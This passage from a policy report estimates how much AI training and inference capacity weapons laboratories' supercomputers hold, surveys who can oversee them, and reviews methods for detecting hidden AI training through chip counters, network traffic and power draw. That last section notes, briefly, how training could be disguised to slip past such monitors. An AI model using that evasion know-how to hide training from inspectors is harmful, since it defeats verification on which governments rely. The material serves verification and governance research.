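| BARC: Anupam-Atulya | 2019 | 1.35 (Linpack) | not found | 4 to 33 | fair for speed, low for AI | BARC |

The dates in the table span 14 years, so it compares public records rather than current computing power. AWE has since commissioned Valiant, and Sarov has almost certainly replaced its 2011 machine. Only the French row is a fair guide to what a laboratory owns now.

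Russia's documented AI machines belong to companies. Parallel.ru's copy of the June 2025 TOP500 lists three computers at Yandex and one at SberCloud. Their core counts imply a total of about 4,500 Nvidia A100s, equivalent to about 1,400 H100s. That is hundreds of times the documented capacity at Sarov.

### Ninety days on EXA1-HE

Each accelerator in EXA1-HE has a 16-bit peak of 989 teraflops without skipping zeros. If the whole machine trained one model for 90 days at 40 per cent of its peak, the formula for training compute would give:

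2,688 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The result depends heavily on how long CEA-DAM could spare the machine and how well the software ran.

| Duration | 20% of peak | 40% of peak | 50% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 90 days | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 365 days | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |

Forty per cent may be too high. EXA1-HE reached about 34 teraflops per superchip on Linpack, compared with 42 for Venado, a machine at the American weapons laboratory Los Alamos that has about 2,360 of the same superchips. CEA-DAM may have limited the chips' power to save energy, or EXA1-HE's network may be slower. Either would also slow AI training, although Linpack and AI training place different demands on a machine.

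Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, has estimated the training compute of many well-known models. The 90-day run would use roughly as much compute as training Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model of 2024 (7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP). EXA1-HE would need about seven and a half months to match the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP), and almost 14 months to match that of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP).

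Developers have also learned to get more from the same amount of computing. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which competed with leading American models of that year, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. EXA1-HE has more chips than that, each with the same 16-bit speed as an H800. At DeepSeek's efficiency, CEA-DAM could have repeated the training run in about six weeks.

The same holds for at least one strong model of 2026. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token (a word or part of one). Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so around 30 trillion tokens require about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That would take EXA1-HE about three months at 30 per cent of its peak speed.

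### The distance to the frontier

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of September 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. EXA1-HE would take 15 years to perform that many, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

Newer models have probably passed that mark, but their developers have not published the figures. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, informally estimates about 10²⁷ operations for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, assuming a cluster equal to 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40 per cent of peak. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ for what is "probably Mythos 5". Both figures are guesses by well-informed outsiders and could easily be off by a factor of two.

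The estimate for Mythos assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which H100s do twice as fast as 16-bit. EXA1-HE's accelerators would gain just as much, so a fair comparison uses 8-bit arithmetic for both. EXA1-HE would then need about 19 years for 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, instead of 39 at 16-bit.

Nobody would start a run of that length, because better chips and methods would become available before it finished. Epoch AI has taken this into account in modelling the longest training run worth attempting. The compute used to train frontier models has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the gap widens by that factor each year that CEA-DAM does not upgrade its machine.

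El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, is the fastest known computer at any weapons laboratory. It reaches 1.81 exaflops on Linpack, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Its core count in June 2025 implied about 43,800 AMD accelerators, each nearly as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. This gives it 16 times the AI capacity of EXA1-HE, but it would still need about 11 months to match the compute used to train Grok 4.

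The commercial site is Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI runs in Tennessee. Epoch AI projected that it would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) gives a later count consistent with this, 2.12 million for Colossus 2 and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, together. Colossus 2 therefore has about 400 times the AI capacity of EXA1-HE and could do the French machine's 90-day run in under six hours.

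Such a site usually divides its chips among many tasks. Epoch AI often estimates capacity from satellite images of cooling equipment, so the true figure could also be somewhat higher or lower. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). An error of that size hardly affects a ratio of 400.

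Comparing only final training runs also understates the gap between the weapons laboratory and AI companies, which use most of their research computing for experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 650 times what EXA1-HE has. Roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training, and in 2024 most of the research share had gone to experiments rather than final runs.

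CEA-DAM could skip many of those experiments by following a published method, since DeepSeek and Moonshot have described much of theirs. But it would then be repeating others' work, with little computing power left to find improvements of its own.

### Why Vulcan's petaflops count for little

Vulcan has a speed of about 7 petaflops in double precision, compared with EXA1-HE's peak of 180, a ratio of about 26. For AI the ratio is 190, because Vulcan reaches at most about 14 petaflops, in 32-bit arithmetic. Ninety days at 40 per cent of that gives:

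1.4 × 10¹⁶ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.4 × 10²² operations.

Vulcan would need about 2,800 years to do the computation that went into training Grok 4. BARC's Atulya would need about 1,200 years, even on the most generous assumption about its chips.

France's processor partition, EXA1-HF, is no better suited to AI. It drew 4.96 megawatts during its Linpack run, according to TOP500's *CEA-HF*, nearly three times the 1.77 megawatts drawn by the newer EXA1-HE. Yet it can match only about 70 H100s.

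A large enough machine built from recent processors could be useful for AI even without accelerators. China's LineShine, the fastest ranked computer in the world, has no accelerators and reaches 2.2 exaflops on Linpack. Tom's Hardware reports that it runs 3.6 times as fast when it mixes in lower-precision numbers, a smaller gain than machines with low-precision accelerators get. That would be nearly 8 exaflops. None of the processor-only machines documented at the five laboratories comes close to LineShine's size.

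### Adapting a model that someone else has trained

A laboratory can use an open-weight model instead of training one from scratch. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them without the developer's help or knowledge. The laboratory can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of material, such as the laboratory's own reports and computer code.

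Suppose CEA-DAM fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 on 10 billion tokens, the equivalent of perhaps 15 million pages:

6 × 32 billion × 10 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ operations.

At a cautious 20 per cent of peak speed, EXA1-HE would finish in about an hour. Even a trillion tokens would take about four days. The job would also fit on a fraction of the machine. Updating all trillion parameters takes about 16 terabytes of memory, at 16 bytes per parameter, and EXA1-HE has about 258 terabytes if its accelerators are the standard version with 96 gigabytes each. Other methods need less memory because they leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of additional ones.

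More ambitious adaptation, such as reinforcement learning, would take longer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores, and most of the computing goes into generating the attempts. This kind of post-training can improve a model more than using the same computing for a bigger initial run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* argues that OpenAI focused on post-training for GPT-5 because it improved the model more for the same computing. A laboratory with a few thousand accelerators and a good open-weight model would probably gain more from post-training that model than from training its own.

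With 33 H100-equivalents, the generous estimate, BARC could complete a fine-tuning run on 10 billion tokens in three or four days. Atulya would not have enough accelerator memory to change every parameter of a model this large, so BARC would have to use one of the methods that need less memory or a smaller model.

### How many copies could EXA1-HE run?

Kimi K2.5's published parameters take up about 600 gigabytes in 4-bit form. Two nodes of EXA1-HE, with eight accelerators between them, have 768 gigabytes of fast memory, so they could hold one copy of the model with about 170 gigabytes left for the text it is processing. At two nodes per copy, the whole machine could hold 336 copies.

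Each copy can serve many users at once. In early 2025, DeepSeek published figures for its service, which ran models of a similar active size on servers with eight H800s each. Over a full day, each server averaged about 8,600 tokens a second, and each user received about 20 tokens a second. At that rate, 336 copies would produce 2.9 million tokens a second, enough for more than 140,000 simultaneous conversations. DeepSeek had tuned its software to its own hardware, and its servers probably had faster links between them than EXA1-HE's do, so half that rate, or about 70,000 conversations, is a safer estimate for EXA1-HE.

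The number falls sharply for AI agents, which work on long tasks and need to keep much more text in memory. If each agent kept 100,000 tokens, memory would hold several thousand of them. They could write and test code or search documents around the clock, and CEA-DAM would not need to ask an outside company for access.

A weapons laboratory can run a model that it could not have trained if a developer is willing to supply one. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, an American weapons laboratory's supercomputer with nearly the same hardware as EXA1-HE and slightly fewer superchips. The model was to be used by researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

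A single copy could run on much smaller machines. The two servers that the physics institute at Dubna added in 2025 have 16 H100s with 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. They could hold Kimi K2.5 with plenty of room to spare and serve several hundred people at once. If VNIIEF or VNIITF could get two such servers, it could give its designers a capable assistant on an isolated network, even with no other AI hardware. Vulcan could also run the model. At a tenth of its 32-bit peak, it would produce roughly 20,000 tokens a second, about as many as Dubna's servers.

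### Data, networks, staff and lost weapons work

Data would be a small obstacle for a training run the size of the French one. FineWeb, a free collection of web text, has about 15 trillion tokens, more than a run of 8 × 10²⁴ operations needs. The laboratory could carry the text into its isolated network on a few large drives, and the parameters of Kimi K2.5 would fit on one portable drive. Matching a leading commercial model would be harder, because developers also use licensed and specially written material that they do not share.

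Storage is also adequate. During training, a machine regularly saves its state so that a broken chip doesn't ruin weeks of work. EXA1-HE's storage system moves 240 gigabytes a second, according to Wiber, so saving the 16-terabyte state of a trillion-parameter model would take just over a minute.

The network is a more serious limit. Accelerators that train one model have to exchange results constantly, and a model that activates different parameters for each token adds to the traffic. EXA1-HE uses the second version of Bull's BXI network. According to CEA, the network hardware handles communication itself, leaving the processors free to calculate. This helps with AI as well as physics. But the links are slower than those in the newest AI clusters, and software written for Nvidia's network would need adapting. If these problems cut the achieved speed from 40 to 20 per cent of peak, a run would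 take twice as long but still be feasible.

France has people who can train large models. Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train Mistral Large 2, two and a half times the total for EXA1-HE's 90-day run. It is unclear whether CEA-DAM has such people with the necessary clearances, but its computing staff have relevant experience. They run 300 A100s for industrial partners and hold workshops to teach those partners to use accelerators. Keeping thousands of chips busy is close to what a supercomputing team already does, but choosing the data and judging the model's behaviour require other skills.

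The biggest drawback would probably be delaying CEA-DAM's weapons work. A 90-day run would keep warhead designers off the newer partition. They could move some calculations to the processor partition, but it has only a fifth of the peak double-precision speed.

CEA-DAM could avoid most of this disruption by training slowly. A tenth of the machine, running for a year at 40 per cent of peak, would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly as many as it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Designers would lose a tenth of their accelerators, no more than a busy centre might set aside for any other large project. Fine-tuning would take up a few hours or days of their machine time.

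### One hardware generation later

New accelerators improve AI speed much more than double-precision speed. Lux, an American machine that entered the TOP500 in November 2026, has just over 4,000 AMD MI355X accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives its speed as 317 petaflops in double precision and 20 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. Each chip therefore reaches about 79 teraflops in double precision, compared with 67 for an H100. Its 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed, or about 2.5 petaflops, which is two and a half times that of an H100.

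CEA-DAM's usual supplier already sells these chips. Bull offers a server with eight MI355Xs and the next version of the BXI network, at 400 gigabits a second per link. If CEA-DAM replaced its 2,688 accelerators one for one, this would change:

- Double-precision peak would rise by about 18 per cent, from 180 to 213 petaflops.
- AI capacity would rise to about 6,800 H100-equivalents, and a 90-day run at 40 per cent of peak would reach 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, the estimate for GPT-4.
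- Memory would triple, because each chip has 288 gigabytes, and so would the number of copies of Kimi K2.5 that the machine could hold.

CEA-DAM is unlikely to buy a machine that speeds up warhead simulation by only 18 per cent. It plans to get an exaflop-class computer, and a peak of one exaflop in double precision would take about 12,600 MI355Xs. That is some 32,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 12 times the present figure, and they would perform about 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. This is a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, and frontier training runs will have grown by the time such a machine is running. Fewer chips would be needed if each had stronger double-precision circuits, and they would probably bring less AI capacity, but a weapons laboratory that buys accelerators for physics will still get a large amount of it.

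AI capacity could grow proportionally more at a laboratory that still uses ordinary processors. Fewer than 90 MI355Xs would match Vulcan's 7 petaflops in double precision and raise its AI capacity from 14 H100-equivalents to more than 200.

Los Alamos plans to replace its classified Crossroads machine, which contains only CPUs, with Mission, a system that will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and do only classified work (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). A sister system, Vision, will handle unclassified research. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratory, expects to fully deploy both in 2027 and 2028 and plans to use the Vera Rubin platform for AI agents as well as simulation (NNSA, 2026). AWE works closely with the American laboratories, so it may well make the same switch with its next machine, if it hasn't already done so with Valiant.

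Buying the chips may take time even where it is legal. The November 2026 TOP500 had only 27 new machines, the fewest in its history, and ITPro attributes this to AI companies buying up memory and other components. CEA-DAM and AWE would compete with customers who order hundreds of thousands of accelerators at a time. BARC would also need an American licence for a machine meant for weapons work, and the Russian laboratories would have to smuggle in their chips.

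## Who can question or inspect these computers today?

No outside body appears to check what the weapons laboratories in these four countries run on their computers. Ministers can ask about this, and auditors in Britain, France and India can examine at least some of the spending. The independent regulators that enter British weapons sites inspect nuclear safety, not computing, and international inspectors have no right to enter any of the five laboratories.

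"Civilian oversight" can mean several things. Ministers control a laboratory if they can give it orders. Parliaments and auditors scrutinise it. They can demand answers and embarrass a minister, but they cannot give the laboratory orders. An independent regulator can legally enter a site and stop work there. An AI agreement would gain most from such a regulator, because a minister who wanted to hide a training run could order the laboratory to keep quiet, and parliament would find out only if somebody talked.

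### Britain's ministers and auditors

Ministers have had direct control of AWE since the Ministry of Defence took ownership in July 2021. The Defence Secretary could ask whether Valiant contains accelerators, and how many. John Healey, Dan Jarvis and Wes Streeting all held the post between June and September 2026, so perhaps none of them has had time to ask.

AWE's spending also gets less scrutiny inside government than most defence spending. AWE belongs to the Defence Nuclear Enterprise, the group of organisations that builds and operates the deterrent. The enterprise spent £12 billion in 2025–26 from a ring-fenced budget, and it now has more authority to approve its own spending. Allison (2026) points out in *New UK Commons committee to scrutinise nuclear spending* that this takes a lot of public money outside the ministry's normal approval chains.

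The National Audit Office audits government departments for Parliament, and its audits cover AWE's spending. In 2025 its head, Gareth Davies, qualified his opinion on the Ministry of Defence's 2024–25 accounts because he could not fully vouch for them. One reason, according to Dunton (2025), in *MoD's accounts qualified over capital project concerns and liability figures*, was that the ministry had no accounting records for projects AWE was carrying out for it, in a portfolio worth £6.13 billion. The ministry had misclassified AWE spending dating back to 2007. About 85 per cent of the overstatement was feasibility work that the ministry had counted as the cost of building assets, according to Beyond the Vote's *Fifth Report* (2026), a third-party summary of the parliamentary report.

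Nothing published connects the error with a computer, but a machine like Valiant would probably appear in the ministry's accounts rather than AWE's. If the ministry could not document £6 billion of AWE projects for its own auditor, its accounts are a poor source for the number of processors in such a machine.

The Commons Public Accounts Committee took up the matter in February 2026. On 23 March it questioned five witnesses, all from the ministry and none from AWE (Public Accounts Committee, 2026). In its June report it called the missing records "completely unacceptable". It also complained that published information on most nuclear programmes was "too vague to allow Parliament to understand and challenge" them (West, *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*). Nine of those programmes will each cost more than £10 billion over their lifetimes. A supercomputer is a small item by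 comparison, and MPs are unlikely to get a useful cost breakdown for one when they cannot get one for a submarine.

Anyone can send the ministry a freedom-of-information request, and any MP can put a written question to it. British Pugwash's *The Compelling Case for Scrutiny of DNE* (2026), a campaign paper, argues that secrecy severely limits the answers. It notes that the ministry withheld the planned in-service dates of its main nuclear upgrades from three years of project data, citing national security, and published no annual update to Parliament on the upgrades for 2023 or 2024. AWE's own annual report is more regular, but the 2024–25 report withholds, for security reasons, two of the 18 main performance indicators that AWE's board follows. None of the others measures computing.

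### A committee that will meet in private

The government has promised to fill part of this gap. On 4 June 2026 it said it would seek to set up a Commons committee on the nuclear enterprise's spending and programmes. According to the UK Government's *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2026), the committee will be based on Commons standing orders rather than a statute, and the House must approve it. The Public Accounts Committee had recommended something similar in 2024. In September 2026 the ministry repeated the promise in its annual update and was still working with Parliament to establish the committee.

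The Prime Minister will appoint the new committee's members, who will meet and take evidence only in private, according to a letter of 5 June to the chair of a House of Lords committee (UK Government, 2026). They will report their findings only to the Prime Minister and the Defence Secretary. The public will get an annual report on the new committee's work, in wording the government has agreed. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the spy agencies, is established by statute and publishes redacted reports of its inquiries, so the need for secrecy alone does not explain why the new committee should publish so little.

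Jarvis and Campbell (2026), replying to a letter about the plan from the Lords committee's chair, said that the new committee was not expected to have powers to work or share information with other committees. It would, however, be able to appoint specialist advisers, including members of the Lords. For computing, this may be the most useful detail in the proposal because, unlike most MPs, an adviser who had run a supercomputing centre would know to ask for the number and type of accelerators and the records of past jobs.

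It is unclear whether the ministry would have to answer. A committee on "expenditure and programmes" could certainly ask what Valiant cost and why AWE needed it, but a question about which programs ran on it last month might fall outside what ministers call a "tightly defined remit". The committee could still learn more about AWE's computers than anyone outside government and its contractors knows now, though it couldn't share what it learned.

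### Regulators at the gate

Britain lets independent inspectors into its weapons laboratory, AWE. The laboratory operates under nuclear site licences and environmental permits, so it answers to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency. ONR (2026) lists six days of inspection at AWE between October 2025 and March 2026. ONR kept the Aldermaston site under enhanced attention from 2013 to March 2025 because of ageing facilities and late building projects.

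ONR's job at AWE is to keep nuclear hazards under control. Its inspectors would look at a supercomputer mainly if AWE relied on a calculation to show that a building or process was safe, and even then they would examine the calculation, not the other work on the machine. The ministry has its own regulator for the safety of the warhead itself. These responsibilities may change, because the ministry has begun implementing the recommendations of John Fingleton's review of nuclear regulation, which the government has promised to complete by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *MoD begins implementing Fingleton Review recommendations*. However, the review is about simplifying regulation, and there is no sign that it will extend regulation to computing.

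The ministry's cyber-defence staff come closest to inspecting AWE's computers. They audit AWE every year against a compliance framework, and in 2024–25 AWE met its target score of 3 out of 4. The audits are meant to keep intruders out. Auditors with that kind of access could presumably also find out what AWE itself is running, but they would report it to the ministry, which owns AWE.

### France publishes by choice

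France is more open than Britain about its weapons computers, but its formal scrutiny of them is hardly stronger. The armed forces ministry pays for CEA-DAM's weapons work. Parliament approves this money each year as part of a much larger programme for military equipment, so deputies don't have to approve any particular computer. Deputies can also summon the people in charge, as they did the head of CEA-DAM in 2018.

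In France, Article 57 of the organic law on the budget lets the leaders and rapporteurs of parliament's finance committees demand any financial or administrative document and carry out checks on the spot, except on secret subjects "concernant la défense nationale" (concerning national defence). The Court of Auditors can examine CEA's accounts, including its military spending, but must keep defence secrets out of what it publishes.

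Article 413-9 of the French penal code lists computer networks ("réseaux informatiques") among the things the state can classify as national defence secrets, alongside documents and processes. A judge who wants classified material has to ask the responsible minister, who consults an independent commission before deciding but does not have to follow its advice.

France also regulates its military nuclear sites separately from civil ones. A delegate for defence nuclear safety, who is independent of CEA-DAM but answers to the defence and industry ministers, supervises safety and radiation protection at the military sites. The national nuclear safety authority oversees power stations and other civil installations. CEA gives talks about EXA1 voluntarily and could stop at any time.

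### Russia's owner also writes the rules

In Russia, formal civilian control runs through the president, who appoints the head and supervisory board of Rosatom, the corporation that owns both weapons laboratories. The 2007 law that created Rosatom also gave it state powers to manage and regulate much of the nuclear sector, so it writes many of the rules for the laboratories it runs.

Russia has a separate nuclear safety regulator, Rostekhnadzor, but the federal atomic energy law it works under does not cover developing, manufacturing or testing nuclear weapons. The Accounts Chamber can audit state corporations, and the Duma votes on the budget. Both review secret spending in private, and neither seems to have published anything about the laboratories' computers.

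Russia's 1993 law on state secrets covers information about the development and production of nuclear warheads and their components. Officials decide whether a computer's speed counts as such information, and a scientist who guesses wrong risks prison. This may be why VNIIEF's staff talk freely about Logos, their commercial software, but describe their own machines only as "petaflop class". In the Bitcoin case, Sarov's town court heard evidence about how people had used a computer there, after VNIIEF itself reported the offence. The court is the only institution outside Rosatom and the security services known to have heard such evidence.

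### India's regulator lost its access in 2000

India's Department of Atomic Energy reports directly to the prime minister. A parliamentary committee examines the department's annual budget, and the Comptroller and Auditor General audits its accounts. In a 2012 report, the auditor found that the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board, which is responsible for nuclear safety, was legally subordinate to the government it was supposed to check.

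The board has not overseen BARC's facilities since 2000, when the government removed them from its remit and BARC set up an internal safety council to do the job. Of the five laboratories, this is the clearest case of an outside regulator losing access it once had.

India's Atomic Energy Act of 1962 lets the government restrict information about nuclear plants in documents, drawings, models or "any other form whatsoever". In December 2025, Parliament voted to replace the act with a law known as SHANTI, which gives the regulatory board statutory status but keeps a power to restrict information. Citizens can send BARC requests under the Right to Information Act, though it may refuse if an answer would harm the state's "security, strategic, scientific or economic interests". The DRDO is exempt from nearly all of that act.

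### How the known facts got out

| State | Fact about computing | How it reached the public | Was there a duty to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | EXA1's node counts and chip types (2025) | CEA talk and TOP500 entries | no |
| Britain | Valiant's name and purpose (2024) | ministry policy paper | no |
| Britain | electricity bought for AWE's main sites (2024–25) | AWE's annual report | probably, under company reporting rules |
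| Russia | Sarov's peak of one petaflop (2011) | news agency report | no |
| Russia | unauthorised mining on Sarov's computers (2017) | court case | only through the court |
| India | Atulya's speed (2019) | speech by BARC's director | no |

Most of these facts are public because a laboratory or its government chose to release them. The two exceptions, which are also the least direct, came from a criminal trial and an electricity bill for whole sites. None of the facts came from a regulator or an auditor.

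Some outsiders know more about these computers than the public does, but all of them have reasons to keep quiet. Bull must know exactly which chips it installed at Bruyères-le-Châtel, and American weapons scientists who work with AWE under the 1958 agreement probably have a good idea of what Valiant can do. American export officials may also learn where some accelerators are going.

### AI rules that stop at defence

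France is the only one of the four countries in the European Union, whose AI Act came into force in 2024. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organisation uses them. Because of the word "exclusively", if CEA-DAM trained a model for warhead engineering and later let an aircraft-engine maker use it on civil designs, the act would apply to the civil use.

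The act would reveal little about CEA-DAM's computers even without the exclusion, since it regulates AI products and their uses and doesn't limit who may own accelerators. A company that plans to sell a general-purpose model in the EU has to notify the European Commission when its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. EXA1-HE could perform that many operations in about three and a half months at 40 per cent of its peak speed, but CEA-DAM would not have to notify anyone about a model trained on it as long as the model stayed within the weapons programme.

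Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Britain and the EU signed in September 2024, reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." A separate paragraph lets governments leave out activities that protect national security, provided those activities respect international law. Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022, and India has never been a member.

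The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts assess published research but cannot inspect laboratories, and the founding resolution limits them to the "non-military domain".

The UN discusses military AI elsewhere, but mostly focuses on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that a group of governmental experts spent ten days on these weapons in 2025, much of it on definitions. Russia insisted on limiting the talks to "lethal" systems, while India preferred a definition that would cover fewer weapons. Even the broadest definition under discussion would not cover a computer that helps to design a warhead. In September 2025, 42 states, including France but not Britain, Russia or India, said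 they were ready to negotiate an agreement.

The General Assembly has also agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026 on what military AI means for peace and security, a subject broad enough for a government to bring up the laboratories' computers. But Bruun and colleagues describe most of the conversations so far as exploratory, with states still settling their terms and main concerns.

### Nuclear inspectors count material

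International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors visit nuclear facilities around the world, mainly to account for uranium and plutonium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept these inspections, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. France, Britain and Russia do not have to, but each has a voluntary agreement that covers only civil material or sites.

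Britain's agreement applies to nuclear material throughout the country, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". That exception is enough to exclude AWE. France and Russia choose which material or facilities to offer. France also accepts inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear community, but Article 84 of the Euratom treaty exempts material that a state is processing for defence or holding in a military establishment.

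The IAEA takes an interest in weapons computing when a country has promised not to build nuclear weapons. Its November 2011 report on Iran described intelligence about computer modelling of a nuclear explosive device and treated it as a possible sign of a weapons programme. France, Britain and Russia have such programmes openly and lawfully, so the agency has no reason to ask them about similar calculations. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it never promised under that treaty not to build weapons.

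In 2006, as part of a nuclear agreement with the United States, India published a plan to separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards. It offered 14 of its 22 power reactors in operation or under construction for safeguards. India alone decided which facilities were civil, based mainly on whether inspections would harm national security.

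The plan also excluded any facility "located in a larger hub of strategic significance", even if the facility did no strategic work. BARC is such a hub, so a reactor there that made only medical isotopes would still have been excluded. The plan listed nine research institutions as civilian, among them the Institute for Plasma Research, which has since acquired a one-petaflop computer. The listing does not open that computer to inspection, because the agency is concerned with nuclear material.

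India held firmly to the rule that kept inspectors out of BARC. Apsara, a small reactor there, used fuel that India had bought from France and agreed to put under safeguards. India offered to move the reactor's core out of BARC so that inspectors would not have to come in.

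## Can an inspector tell a weapons simulation from AI training without learning secrets?

An inspector probably can't yet reliably tell a weapons simulation from AI training without learning secrets. The inspector needs to know whether the machine is training large models. Reading the programs would show this, but no weapons laboratory can allow it, because the host needs to be sure that the inspector learns nothing about warheads. The inspector therefore has to judge a computation by its side effects. In published tests, sensors and software recognised AI training about 97 or 98 per cent of the time, but apparently nobody has tried them on a full weapons code, and some physics simulations may look very much like training.

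### The signs of training

Number format is the most obvious difference. Nvidia's data-centre chips have counters that record how busy each kind of arithmetic unit is. A traditional simulation keeps the 64-bit units busy and leaves the low-precision ones nearly idle, while training does the reverse. Training disguised as 64-bit work would run at about a fifteenth of the speed on EXA1-HE. However, physics simulations are moving towards low precision. Nvidia now supplies software that imitates 64-bit arithmetic on low-precision units, and laboratories have reason to use it as chipmakers cut back the 64-bit circuits. If they do, busy low-precision units would no longer be good evidence of AI training.

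Counters can also show how much of the work is matrix multiplication, and how many operations a chip performs for each number it fetches from memory. AI training multiplies large, dense matrices and uses each number many times. A code that simulates moving material mostly updates each grid cell from its neighbours, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. But weapons laboratories also calculate the properties of materials from microscopic physics, which can involve large, dense matrices too.

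Memory use is a weaker clue. A training program usually fills the memory to a steady level soon after it starts. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the timing of that rise to detect disguised training. But a simulation may also load its grid at the start and hold it throughout, and any program can reserve memory it doesn't need.

The pattern of traffic between chips is more distinctive. Accelerators that train one model together usually combine their corrections to its parameters at every step, which can mean exchanging billions of numbers. In a simulation of moving material, each chip holds one region of the grid and mainly swaps the values along its borders with a few neighbours. Network equipment can count the bytes that pass between each pair of nodes. The difference is less clear when a simulation includes radiation and neutrons,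 because they cross the whole weapon and calculating their paths requires exchanges between distant regions. Developers can also train models with only occasional exchanges, which could help someone hide a training run.

Power draw has the same rhythm as the traffic. In each training step the chips calculate together and then wait while they exchange results, so the whole machine's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector designed to detect this rhythm in a building's power supply, even if its timing drifts. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports much finer measurements of the current to a single chip. These showed when in each step the program updates the model's parameters, because the chip briefly draws less power. Programs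 other than AI training can have the same rhythm that these methods detect.

The length of a run is easy to read from a machine's job records. Large training runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks, but large simulations can too. Both save their state regularly, so an operator can divide either into a series of short jobs.

### What the experiments found

Classifying computing work without invading users' privacy, or when users cheat, was still an open problem in 2024, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024). Researchers have since made progress on both. Most have taught software to recognise training from labelled examples. Kimpson instead tested software that learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). The idea came from *Mechanisms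 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025).

| Study | Sensor | Data | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | nine built-in chip readings, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU | 98.2% accuracy | 3.1% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | current probe on one Nvidia H200 | 930 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy | no separate figure found |
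| Kimpson | current probe on one H200 | 23.4 hours of recordings | flagged at least 99.9% of training windows | one in 8.8 hours of declared work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | power meter for a whole building | simulated five-minute traces | detected at least 96% of undisguised runs | 1%, set in advance |

These rates are less impressive on a large machine. If the 3.1 per cent applied to every accelerator in EXA1-HE, the software would wrongly flag about 80 of the 2,688 chips at any moment when no training was under way. An inspector could respond only when the software flagged hundreds of chips at once. That would filter out random errors, but not a physics code that the software always mistakes for training.

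The experiments provide little evidence about such codes. Gargiulo and Kulp's 25 non-AI workloads were an idle chip and small routines run in a loop, such as sorting and matrix multiplication. Rahman and Tajdari's 65 scientific computing runs included fast Fourier transforms and simulations of many interacting bodies, but even these are much simpler than a code that couples moving matter, neutrons and radiation.

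Researchers could narrow this gap without access to secrets. Weapons laboratories release small stand-in programs so that computer makers can tune hardware for them. AWE, for example, helped develop CloverLeaf, which simulates the flow of a compressible fluid. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) outlines a classification process that starts by collecting labelled recordings of workloads on each type of hardware. A laboratory could supply such recordings for its stand-in programs, though not for its real ones.

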